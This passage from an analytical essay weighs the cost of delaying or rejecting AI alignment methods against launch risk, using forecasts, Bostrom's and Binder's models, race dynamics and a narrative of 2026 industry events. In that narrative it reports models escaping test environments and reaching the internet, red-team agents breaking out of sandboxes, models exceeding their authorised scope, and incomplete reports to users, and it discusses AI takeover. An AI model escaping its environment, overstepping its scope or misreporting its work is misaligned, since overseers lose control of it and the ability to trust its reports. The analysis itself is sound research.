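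The methods may also have harmed abilities that nobody measured, and the agents have no score to improve when a failure has no benchmark. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence more fairly.

### Dangers that a well-aligned system might reduce

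Withholding a method can also prolong dangers unrelated to AI. A very capable, well-aligned system might help people detect outbreaks, design vaccines or verify arms agreements. If its release has to wait for an alignment method, people face these dangers for longer. Ordinary disease and ageing are the largest of them, but a pandemic or nuclear war could kill a large share of humanity at once.

Published estimates of these dangers come from forecasters' judgement or from historical records. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, describe a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chance that various causes would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gave his own estimates of the chance of existential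 catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) over the next century. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used four centuries of records to estimate how often very large epidemics occur.

| Danger | Published estimate | Rough yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity | 4% (superforecasters) or 8% (experts) by 2100 | 0.05% or 0.11% |
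| An engineered pathogen kills a tenth of humanity | 0.8% (superforecasters) or 3% (experts) by 2100 | 0.01% or 0.04% |
| Nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 over a century (Ord) | 0.001% |
| An engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe | 1 in 30 over a century (Ord) | 0.03% |
| An epidemic as severe as the 1918 influenza | 0.3% to 1.9% a year, depending on the period (Marani and colleagues) | 0.3% to 1.9% |

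The yearly figures in the first four rows are based on a constant level of danger, but the danger surely changes over time. The figure in the last row is much higher mostly because the 1918 influenza killed well under a tenth of humanity.

History does little to narrow down the risk of nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but even if the yearly chance had been 3.7%, more than 30 times the experts' figure, there would have been about a 5% chance of getting through 81 years without one being used. The forecasts rest mainly on judgement, and the experts and superforecasters in the tournament still disagreed after months of discussion.

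Even so, the estimates give a sense of scale. The first two rows add up to about 0.06% a year for the superforecasters and 0.15% for the experts. If an aligned system would halve both dangers on release, a year's delay would add between 0.03 and 0.075 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The delay would more than make up for that if it lowered the launch risk by even 0.1 percentage points. On these figures, pandemics and nuclear war are a weak reason to rush the release of a very capable system, though the case would be stronger if the true hazard were ten times higher.

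More capable AI may also make these dangers worse. According to thezvi, OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The median fell back to 0.4% if DNA orders had to be screened and the models had stronger protections.

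If a new system would raise the yearly risk by anything like that much, delaying its release could save lives even if its alignment method was sound. A well-aligned system will still do harm if its developers want it to, for example by helping them build weapons, and a sound method does not stop criminals from using a different model. But some alignment methods reduce misuse by making a model refuse dangerous requests even when the user disguises them. If the company is going to release the model anyway, withholding such a method when it is sound leaves everyone exposed to a risk the method could have reduced.

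## What does a delay cost the long-term future?

If people settle other star systems, far more people could live in the future than are alive now. On the impersonal view, which counts possible future lives as well as existing ones, a delay in using a sound alignment method could therefore matter long after everyone alive today has died. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that delaying space settlement would be an enormous loss on this view, but he concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

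### How a second of delay could cost 10^29 lives

Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has roughly 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). By one estimate, an advanced civilisation could use the energy of each star to run computers that perform 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the stars together could power 10^38 simulated minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, each century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10^29 fewer lives.

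Bostrom made a second estimate with biological humans for readers who doubt that a simulated mind could be a person. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 lives. Both estimates assume the lives would be worth living.

These numbers seem to support acting quickly. If reviewers held up a sound method for one day, and people therefore settled space one day later, the loss would be about 10^18 lives even by the biological estimate.

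### Why Bostrom still puts safety first

A delay would do far less harm than extinction because it would lose only the beginning of the future. Suppose people could use galaxies, which last for billions of years, for one billion years. Starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that time, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of never starting. Bostrom therefore judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same ratio, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about one in a billion.

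The number of lives per second doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally, whether it is 10^29 or 10^13.

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates how much of the universe moves permanently out of reach each year because the expansion of space is accelerating. The region that people could still affect is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, and the radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by about one part in 5 billion a year, or three galaxies out of 20 billion. At this rate, a delay of 50 million years would lose 1%, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20%. The proportions are much the same for spacecraft that travel at only 2% of the speed of light.

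Ord's figures depend on the standard cosmological model and would need redoing if the expansion of the universe turned out not to be accelerating. They also leave out the loss from stars burning unused. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* includes that loss and still gives only about one part in 10 billion a year, following Christiano's argument that a universe some 10 billion years old is unlikely to be running down much faster than that. This reasoning is loose, but all three estimates of the loss are tiny, and Bostrom's is the largest.

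### When does a false rejection matter on this view?

Suppose a company would release its system a year earlier if it accepted a method, and an unsound method would add five percentage points to the risk of existential catastrophe. If the only harm from a false rejection were the year's delay, a false rejection would lose one billionth of the future's value (R) and a false acceptance would lose 5% of it (A). The company should then accept the method only if the chance of its being unsound was below about 1 in 50 million. No review could establish that the chance was so low, so the company would never accept any method.

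But waiting has risks too. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity's prospects, R is about a million times larger than if we counted only the lost year. The highest acceptable chance that the method is unsound then rises to about 1 in 50, a standard that a good review might meet.

If the system will ship on the same day with or without a sound method, rejecting the method causes no delay. In the earlier example, though, rejecting it raised the risk of a catastrophe at launch from 5% to 8%. If the catastrophe would be existential, that three-percentage-point increase is as bad as a delay of 30 million years.

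On Bostrom's view, withholding a sound method does serious harm only if it makes people less likely to ever reach a good future. That could happen if the developer launches with a worse method, some other catastrophe comes first, a less careful developer takes the lead, or a temporary delay becomes permanent.

The size of the future also doesn't justify a delay that makes the launch no safer. Suppose reviewers spend six months rereading an argument and miss the same flaws again. If the background risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year, those six months add about 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. By Bostrom's estimate, that is as bad as a delay of 500,000 years.

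### How long is it worth waiting?

Binder (2021) built a simple model of this choice. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the model weighs the background risk that builds up during a delay against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligent system.

Let h be the background hazard, p the risk that a launch fails, and r the rate at which safety work reduces p. A successful launch permanently removes the background hazard, and a failed one ends humanity's prospects. The aim is to maximise the chance of success.

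Waiting raises the chance that the launch will succeed by rp a year. It also exposes people to the hazard h, but this affects the result only in the cases where the launch would have succeeded, which are a share 1 − p of the total. The expected loss from waiting is therefore h(1 − p) a year. Waiting pays until the gain has fallen to the level of the loss, which happens when

rp/(1 − p) = h

Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, while the background hazard is 0.1% a year. In the first year, waiting gains about two percentage points and loses less than a tenth of a point. The yearly gain and loss are equal after about 29 years, when the launch risk is just under 1%.

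| Years waited | Launch risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 99.0% | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Launching nine years before the best date or eleven years after it loses less than one percentage point, while launching immediately loses 16. Holding a sound method in review for an extra year near the best date therefore does little harm.

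The harm from losing a sound method altogether depends on whether the developer is willing to wait. Suppose a method would halve the launch risk whenever it was used. A developer who launches today without it accepts a 20% risk instead of 10%. A patient developer can make up for the missing method with about six and a half more years of other safety work, during which the background hazard adds only about 0.6 percentage points of risk.

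Waiting helps only if the developer adopts the results of the other work. Reviewers who keep rejecting sound methods slow the fall in launch risk. If the risk fell by 5% a year instead of 10%, the best wait would lengthen to about 46 years and the overall chance of success would drop from 96.2% to 93.7%. If it fell by less than 0.4% a year, waiting would not help, and the developer should launch at a risk of 20%.

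The best wait also depends on the background hazard, h. Ord's estimates of existential risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics add up to roughly 0.03% a year, and at that rate the best wait is about 40 years. At 1% a year, it is about eight years. A hazard of 1% is hard to defend for nuclear war and pandemics alone, but h also includes the chance that another developer launches a dangerous system first.

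The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites an argument by Aschenbrenner (2020) that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve long-run survival by shortening the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk at first. A delay that also held back protective technologies would do more harm than the model implies.

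The person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect people who already exist. If a successful launch would let those people live far longer, the same launch risk of 20% justifies a wait of less than a year on this view. Two people who agree on every fact about an AI system could therefore disagree by almost three decades about when to launch it. The views differ mainly in which deaths count against waiting. Bostrom assumes that existing people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year, which is 25 times the background hazard in the example. On the impersonal view, those deaths are a loss, but later generations can still reach the good future. On the person-affecting view, that does not make up for the people who missed it, so waiting stops being worthwhile when the launch risk has fallen only to about 19%.

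### Would an AI takeover destroy the future's value?

Bostrom treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of nearly everything. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett accepts this for a giant asteroid, which could leave no civilisation behind. But he points out that AI systems that wiped out or disempowered humanity could then settle the galaxies. If they had experiences or preferences of their own, a utilitarian should give their welfare equal weight. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which a utilitarian need not share.

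He still regards human extinction as terrible for the people alive when it happens, but he thinks haste is often in their interests because advanced AI could help them live longer. He supposes that a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction, and that AI-enabled medicine would otherwise have prevented every death in those ten years. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would then die because of the pause, which would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The assumption about medicine is very favourable to haste, since no treatment reaches everyone at once.

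Barnett concedes that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that, for example, AI systems might not be conscious or a takeover might lead to immense suffering. But he complains that people who favour delay seldom provide evidence for such claims. Commenters on his post replied that AI systems probably would not care about the things people value, whereas the next human generation will share most of this generation's values through its genes and culture. Barnett had made a similar argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), and a commenter on that essay expected people to devote a growing share of their wealth to altruism, which would make a future under human control more valuable. Barnett answers that developers will train AI systems on human data, so the systems' values will not be arbitrary, and that with so little evidence either way it is best to suspend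 judgement.

How much this matters depends on how good an AI-run future would be. If it would be worth 99% as much as a future guided by people, a takeover would lose 1% of the future's value, and removing one percentage point of takeover risk would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. If lost time were the only cost of waiting, Barnett's argument would require the two futures to be almost exactly equal in value.

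The background hazard is a better argument against delay, because a pandemic that killed everyone before advanced AI existed would leave neither a human-run nor an AI-run civilisation. If an AI-run future would be worth half as much as a human one, the best wait in Binder's model is still about 22 years. At 90% it is about seven years, and above roughly 95% launching at once is best. Nobody can estimate the value of an AI-run future that precisely. But someone who expects it to be about as good as a human one has little reason to delay for the sake of the long-term future, while someone who expects it to contain no conscious beings has as much reason to delay as Bostrom did.

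If Barnett is right, rejecting a sound method when the system will ship anyway also does less harm to the long-term future. The extra launch risk would still threaten everyone alive, but less of the future's value would depend on avoiding it.

### Do possible lives add up?

Bostrom says his conclusion requires that a person's welfare not count for less because many other happy people exist or because that person lives later. He thinks both conditions can be relaxed somewhat. For example, a future's value might depend partly on its diversity, which may grow more slowly than its population, but the conclusion still holds if another significant part of that value keeps growing with population.

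Many people would reject the first condition more completely. They think making existing people happy is good, but failing to create a happy person harms nobody. On that view, the 10^29 lives are not a loss, and a delay matters only for how it affects people who exist anyway. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2003, arguing that someone who holds such a view has to balance the risk that existing people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe, while a standard utilitarian should always choose safety.

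Someone who counts every future life may also doubt that there will be so many. A summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that a high risk of extinction makes reducing the risk seem more urgent, but also makes civilisation less likely to survive into distant centuries. If civilisation faced a 20% risk of extinction every century, even after a successful launch, it would last about 450 years on average. A year's delay would then take up about 1/450 of its expected future instead of a billionth, so the delay would have to reduce the launch risk by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Reducing existential risk has overwhelming value only if the danger later falls to a very low level and stays there. Binder's model assumes this, because in it a successful launch ends the danger.

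Discounting has a similar effect. If welfare counts for 1% less each year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, which is 10 million times Bostrom's figure of one in a billion. Binder's model adds the discount rate to the background hazard, so a rate of 1% shortens the best wait from 29 years to about seven. Above about 2.5%, the developer should launch immediately, at a risk of 20%.

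These results assume that life after a successful launch would be so good that the years before it hardly matter. Bostrom's 2026 paper shows that discounting can also favour waiting. If AI would make people's lives longer but no better, most of the benefit lies centuries away, so discounting shrinks it, while the risk of dying in a failed launch is immediate.

Utilitarians commonly object to discounting future lives because when someone suffers doesn't affect how bad the suffering is. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Economists often discount anyway. *The AI Dilemma* describes a model by Jones, with a constant discount rate, in which a society chooses how long to run an AI system that brings fast growth and a yearly risk of extinction. A recommendation from such a model does not refute Bostrom's argument, because it partly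 reflects the judgement that later lives count for less, which he does not share.

One common reason for discounting the future is that it may never arrive. Binder's model already includes that possibility in the background hazard, so a developer who also discounts for it will count it twice and launch too soon.

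## Will a less careful developer deploy first?

A developer that withholds a sound method may not keep dangerous AI out of the world, because a less careful company could deploy its own system first. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, compared the developers' position to a race through a minefield in which one mine could kill all the racers. Running too fast may set off a mine, but going too slowly lets more reckless racers get ahead.

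The comparison assumes that very capable AI is coming soon, that it may well be misaligned, and that developers will struggle to tell whether it is. Some will continue anyway for money or power. Karnofsky hoped that cautious developers would stay strong enough to contain the others by stopping dangerous deployments or limiting the damage. They would probably need powerful AI of their own. Safe systems could patch security holes before hostile ones exploited them, or help governments detect dangerous projects. He concluded that a developer should wait while its system might cause a catastrophe, and deploy it urgently once it is safe. A developer that withholds a sound method might already be able to deploy safely without knowing it.

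### When is waiting the greater risk?

Suppose a company could use a new alignment method to launch a very capable system today, with a 5% risk of catastrophe. Six more months of review would reduce that risk to 2%. A rival's system would carry a 20% risk. Only the first launch would affect the outcome, because a system that works would prevent the other one from causing a catastrophe.

If the rival has a 30% chance of launching during the review, the risk from waiting is 30% × 20% + 70% × 2%, or 7.4%. This is higher than the 5% risk from launching now, so the company should launch. If the rival's chance is only 10%, the risk from waiting is 3.8%, and the company should wait. The two choices are equally risky when the rival's chance of launching during the review is (5 − 2)/(20 − 2), or about 17%.

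The break-even point depends on how much safer the review makes the launch and on how careless the rival is. The company's launch risk today is 5% in every row.

| Company's launch risk after review | Rival's launch risk | Chance of the rival going first at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 6% |
| 2% | 20% | 17% |
| 2% | 10% | 38% |
| 2% | 5% | 100% |
| 4% | 20% | 6% |
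| 5% | 20% | 0% |

The company loses nothing by waiting if the rival is as careful as the company is today. If the review makes the launch no safer, any chance that the careless rival will launch first is a reason not to wait.

A rival also lowers the acceptance threshold. Suppose the company is 80% sure that its method is sound, and that its launch risk is 2% if the method is sound and 17% if it is not, an average of 5%. The review would settle the question, and the company would replace an unsound method with one that brought the risk down to 2%. If there is a 30% chance of being overtaken by a rival whose launch risk is 20%, withholding a sound method raises the risk from 2% to 7.4%, so R, the loss from a false rejection, is 5.4 points. Accepting an unsound method raises the risk from 7.4% to 17%, so A, the loss from a false acceptance, is 9.6 points. The threshold is A/(A + R) = 9.6/15,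 or 64%, and the company should accept. With a 10% chance of being overtaken, the threshold is 88% and the company should wait. With no rival it is 100%, because a company that cares only about launch risk then gains nothing by launching before the review ends.

All of this assumes that the first successful launch protects everyone from the second. Suppose instead that the rival will launch eventually, whatever the company does, and that the company's system does nothing to stop a catastrophe. The chance that at least one launch goes wrong is then 24% if the company launches now and 21.6% if it waits, so waiting is safer even if the rival is certain to go first. A company that cites competition as its reason to launch now should therefore be able to explain how its system would make the rival's less dangerous.

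### How competition reduces precautions

In the example, the rival's carelessness is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race could itself make developers careless.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team can therefore win by being more capable or by taking less care, and capability matters more when μ is larger.

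Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own level of safety.

If five teams have an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, and none knows how capable any team is, including itself, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. When a team lowers its safety, s, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/2, or 0.005. Each extra win is worth s, so the team gains 0.005s. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one case in five where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.002. The gain equals the loss when s is 0.4, so the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. In general, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum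 of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams.

Applying the paper's formulas with a μ of 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

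Enmity between teams always adds to the danger, and having more teams usually does. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also adds to it. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters greatly. With a μ of 10 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 0.75% with two teams but 0.04% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

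Nobody knows the real value of μ or e, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that the teams agree about the risk and that every precaution slows a team down. A long review does, but a sound method that was ready to use might cause almost no delay. A team that accepted the method could be safer without falling behind, while a team that withheld it would need slower precautions to be as safe.

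### What can a developer do with a lead?

When all capabilities are public, the leader in the model chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses 0.3, and doubling the lead doubles the safety level. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom describes a real-world version in which the leading developer uses some or all of its lead to take extra precautions.

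Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. It ends by itself when a competitor catches up, since the frontrunner can then no longer wait and still be first. If the case for more precautions is very strong, the competitor might agree to stop as well. But Bostrom expects the pause to expire as more developers reach the same level.

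Even a short lead could be useful if it comes at the right time. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a developer has built a deployable system, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He suggests weeks to months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fairly rapid progress. Suppose the rival in the earlier example is between four and 16 months behind, with every point in that range equally likely. A six-month review has a one-in-six chance of letting the rival launch first, which makes the total risk 5%, the same as launching now. A four-month review doesn't give the rival time to launch first. If it reduces the launch risk to 2.5%, the company should end the review at four months.

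Some precautions may take longer than any developer's lead over its competitors. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* proposes that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever is less. "Careful" here means only a better than 25% chance of success. If the reckless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three. The argument draws on other engineering where failure has severe consequences, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch. These comparisons make some delay very likely, but they are little help in estimating how much delay a developer that already had a sound method would still face.

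Leads between AI developers seem to be short. Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was a few months. The releases of November 2026 fit that description. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days, as well as one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on one benchmark, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. OpenAI reported that its new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. These figures are only a rough guide to who is ahead, because companies choose which results to publish and may have stronger systems that they have not released.

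Having several rivals close behind makes it more likely that one will launch first. If each of three rivals independently has a 10% chance of launching during the review, the chance that at least one does is 27%, above the break-even point of 17%. But a chance above break-even favors launching at once only if the rivals are careless. If the first rival to launch is equally likely to have a launch risk of 20% or 5%, waiting carries a risk of about 4.8%, slightly less than launching at once.

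### What did rivals do while OpenAI held back?

OpenAI delayed its work several times in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which Rodriguez blamed on competition. If she is right, the pause had less effect on OpenAI's rivals than they had on the pause.

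In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and cut its training environments off from the internet. These protections matter most during training because models in development may not yet have completed their alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

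An 11-day pause gives rivals little opportunity to launch first. If a rival had a 10% chance of launching first during a six-month delay, spread evenly over that time, it would have about a 0.6% chance in 11 days. With the launch risks in the earlier example, this would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's longest delay began in late September, when it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what it had done. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Google, Anthropic and Alibaba all released new models before then. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October and two more Gemini 4 models on 10 and 12 November. Anthropic released Claude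 Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Alibaba released Qwen4-Max a week later.

OpenAI's delay probably didn't cause these releases. The other companies must have begun building the models well before late September, and Anthropic, which was about to list its shares, had its own reason to launch in November. A rival could have launched a few weeks early to take advantage of the delay, but neither Bloomberg nor TecAdmin reports that any did.

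It is also unclear whether any of these rivals was less careful than OpenAI. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had breached real organisations during tests. But Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations that passed its checks and to some enterprise customers.

The delay does not seem to have hurt OpenAI badly. On the day of the release, it could again claim to beat Anthropic on one test, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It is less clear whether the wait made the product safer. One of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults was that it communicated poorly with users about its work, and thezvi's account of incomplete reports from GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that this problem remained.

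These events are weak evidence about a race to deploy a system that could end in catastrophe. In 2026 the companies were competing mainly for customers, and a company that released its model second could still sell it. If the first company to deploy a very capable system gained a lasting advantage, two months could matter much more.

### Do other developers want to slow down?

When Karnofsky made the minefield comparison, he imagined two companies that both wanted to move slowly but each feared the other would finish first, so they could make a deal. By July 2025 he thought this explained almost nothing about the AI race. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that too many developers do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better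 chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

If he is right, a careful developer cannot expect others to copy its restraint. In the race model, when enmity is below 1, the leader can choose a safety level above its lead because the team behind also fears a disaster and will not drop all its precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Against a team that sees no danger and takes no precautions, it can choose only 0.3 if it wants to stay ahead, which raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%.

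Rivals who wouldn't slow down if a careful developer held back presumably wouldn't speed up if it hurried. A common objection to racing is that it makes rivals race faster, but this carries less weight if they are already going as fast as they can. The developer then only needs to ask how far behind they are and how dangerous their systems would be.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that some company leaders might be more worried than they admit in public. Karnofsky replied that he was well placed to know what the big players say in private, and that it would surprise him greatly if most of them secretly wanted to slow down. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic, because his wife is a co-founder and its president, and his argument supports the company's decision to keep competing. He says he would prefer AI to develop more slowly.

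Events since the interview are slight evidence against his view. Bloomberg reports that after the security incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said it would make sense to pace development. But neither stopped releasing models, and even if both slowed down, they could do little about a third company that was unwilling to.

### Could the developer give the method to its rivals?

Karnofsky thinks a careful company at the frontier can help by developing safety measures so cheap that its competitors adopt them too. Even a competitor that cares only about profit may want a good alignment method, because alignment makes a system more useful as well as safer.

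Sharing the method can reduce the harm from waiting. Suppose the company in the first example gives its method to the rival, whose launch risk falls from 20% to 8%. If the rival still has a 30% chance of launching first, waiting now carries a risk of 3.8% instead of 7.4%, so the company can finish its review. The break-even chance of the rival launching first rises from 17% to 50%.

The company could even share a method that it is not yet ready to rely on itself. The company can wait for the review, but a rival that will launch anyway needs less evidence to justify using the method, provided that the rival keeps its other safeguards.

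The main danger of sharing the method is that it leads the rival to launch sooner. If the rival's chance of going first rises from 30% to 60%, the risk from waiting is 5.6%, which is still lower than if we wait without sharing but slightly higher than if we launch now. Sharing could also help the rival build more capable systems. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) suggests that when findings could speed up capabilities as well as improve safety, researchers consider sharing them only with groups working to reduce the risks.

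### Can a sound method make deployment more dangerous?

Guest and colleagues also describe how better alignment could increase the overall risk, a problem they call a "dangerous valley". A company that deploys a risky system keeps the profits while other people bear much of the harm, so it may accept more risk than is good for society. A better alignment method could then make a system safe enough for the company to want to deploy it, but not safe enough for everyone else.

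For example, suppose a company is willing to launch a system at any risk below 5%, but the launch benefits society only if the risk is below 1%. At a launch risk of 10%, the company holds the system back. A new method then cuts the risk to 3%, and the company launches. The method works, but it has raised the risk people actually face from zero to 3%. They would have been better off if the company had not launched, or if the method had cut the risk to 0.5%.

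If competition would have made the company launch at a 10% risk anyway, the same method lowers that risk by seven percentage points. The valley is therefore a reason to withhold a sound method only if withholding it would stop the launch.

People may also trust an accepted method too much. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks to GPT-6 Astra with greater confidence. But it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model was not good enough at staying within scope.

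Greater trust can cancel out an improvement in safety. If a method halves the harm from each task that users hand over, but they hand over three times as many, total harm rises by half. Users may still benefit overall, since they also get three times as much useful work. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, though, the extra work may not make up for the extra risk.

Guest and colleagues recommend remedies other than rejecting the method. Regulators could license deployments and block those that pose more risk than society will accept. Outside auditors could check how well aligned a system is, and developers could keep the ability to withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. Guest and colleagues are confident that alignment work would be very beneficial overall with such measures in place.

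### Would a pause send the work somewhere less careful?

A government that orders a pause may also help less careful developers. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) expected a pause to push AI research underground and into countries with looser safety rules. Illegal laboratories in countries that had paused could rent training hardware in countries that had not, and would probably take less care over safety. She thought a worldwide pause was unlikely, and opposed even an effective one because enforcing it could lead to a permanent global tyranny.

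She also argued that a pause would make alignment research worse by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4, and could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. The point about research hardly applies to a company that withholds one method, because its researchers can still test their ideas on its strongest models.

A pause can reduce total risk even if some projects move elsewhere. Suppose ten projects each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 18%. A pause stops eight of them, and the other two move to a country where less oversight raises their risk to 6% each. The total falls to about 12%. The pause would increase total risk only if the risk from each relocated project rose above roughly 10%. Belrose's objection is strong if most projects would move, or if those that moved would become far more dangerous.

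Supporters of a pause have also suggested ways to limit the movement. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes David Manheim's proposal for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency would fast-track small AI systems and closely monitor the most advanced ones. Governments might pause only until the agency was running, and they would restrict chip exports only to countries that refused to cooperate. The proposal depends on international agreement, which a company deciding about its own system cannot count on. Belrose doubts that enough countries would join.

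A company acting alone stops only its own launch, so any work that moves elsewhere offsets more of the benefit. If its engineers and customers leave for a rival with a launch risk of 20%, stopping the launch may not have reduced the overall risk. Few of them are likely to leave over a review of a few weeks, but many might if the review had no end date.

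## Is declining to accept an irreversible choice?

Many people treat rejecting an alignment method as a safer mistake than trusting a misaligned system. A company that rejects a method this year can usually accept it next year, but it may never get control back after handing important work to a misaligned system.

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open. A developer of very capable AI cannot always count on this benefit. It loses the chance to accept if a rival acts first or if its temporary refusal becomes permanent, and its refusal is then irreversible too.

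### How waiting can beat both choices

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that a society should be slower to convert natural areas irreversibly when it is unsure what they will be worth. Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with a forest. A government knows what crops would earn if it cleared the land, but not what the forest is worth, since the forest might contain valuable genetic information. Because clearing can't be undone, waiting lets the government learn more while it can still choose either option.

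The same calculation applies to an alignment method. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a method is sound. Relying on it for a very capable system would bring a benefit of 100 if the method is sound and a harm of 400 if it is not. Accepting the method now is worth 90% × 100 − 10% × 400, or 50, while refusing it permanently is worth 0.

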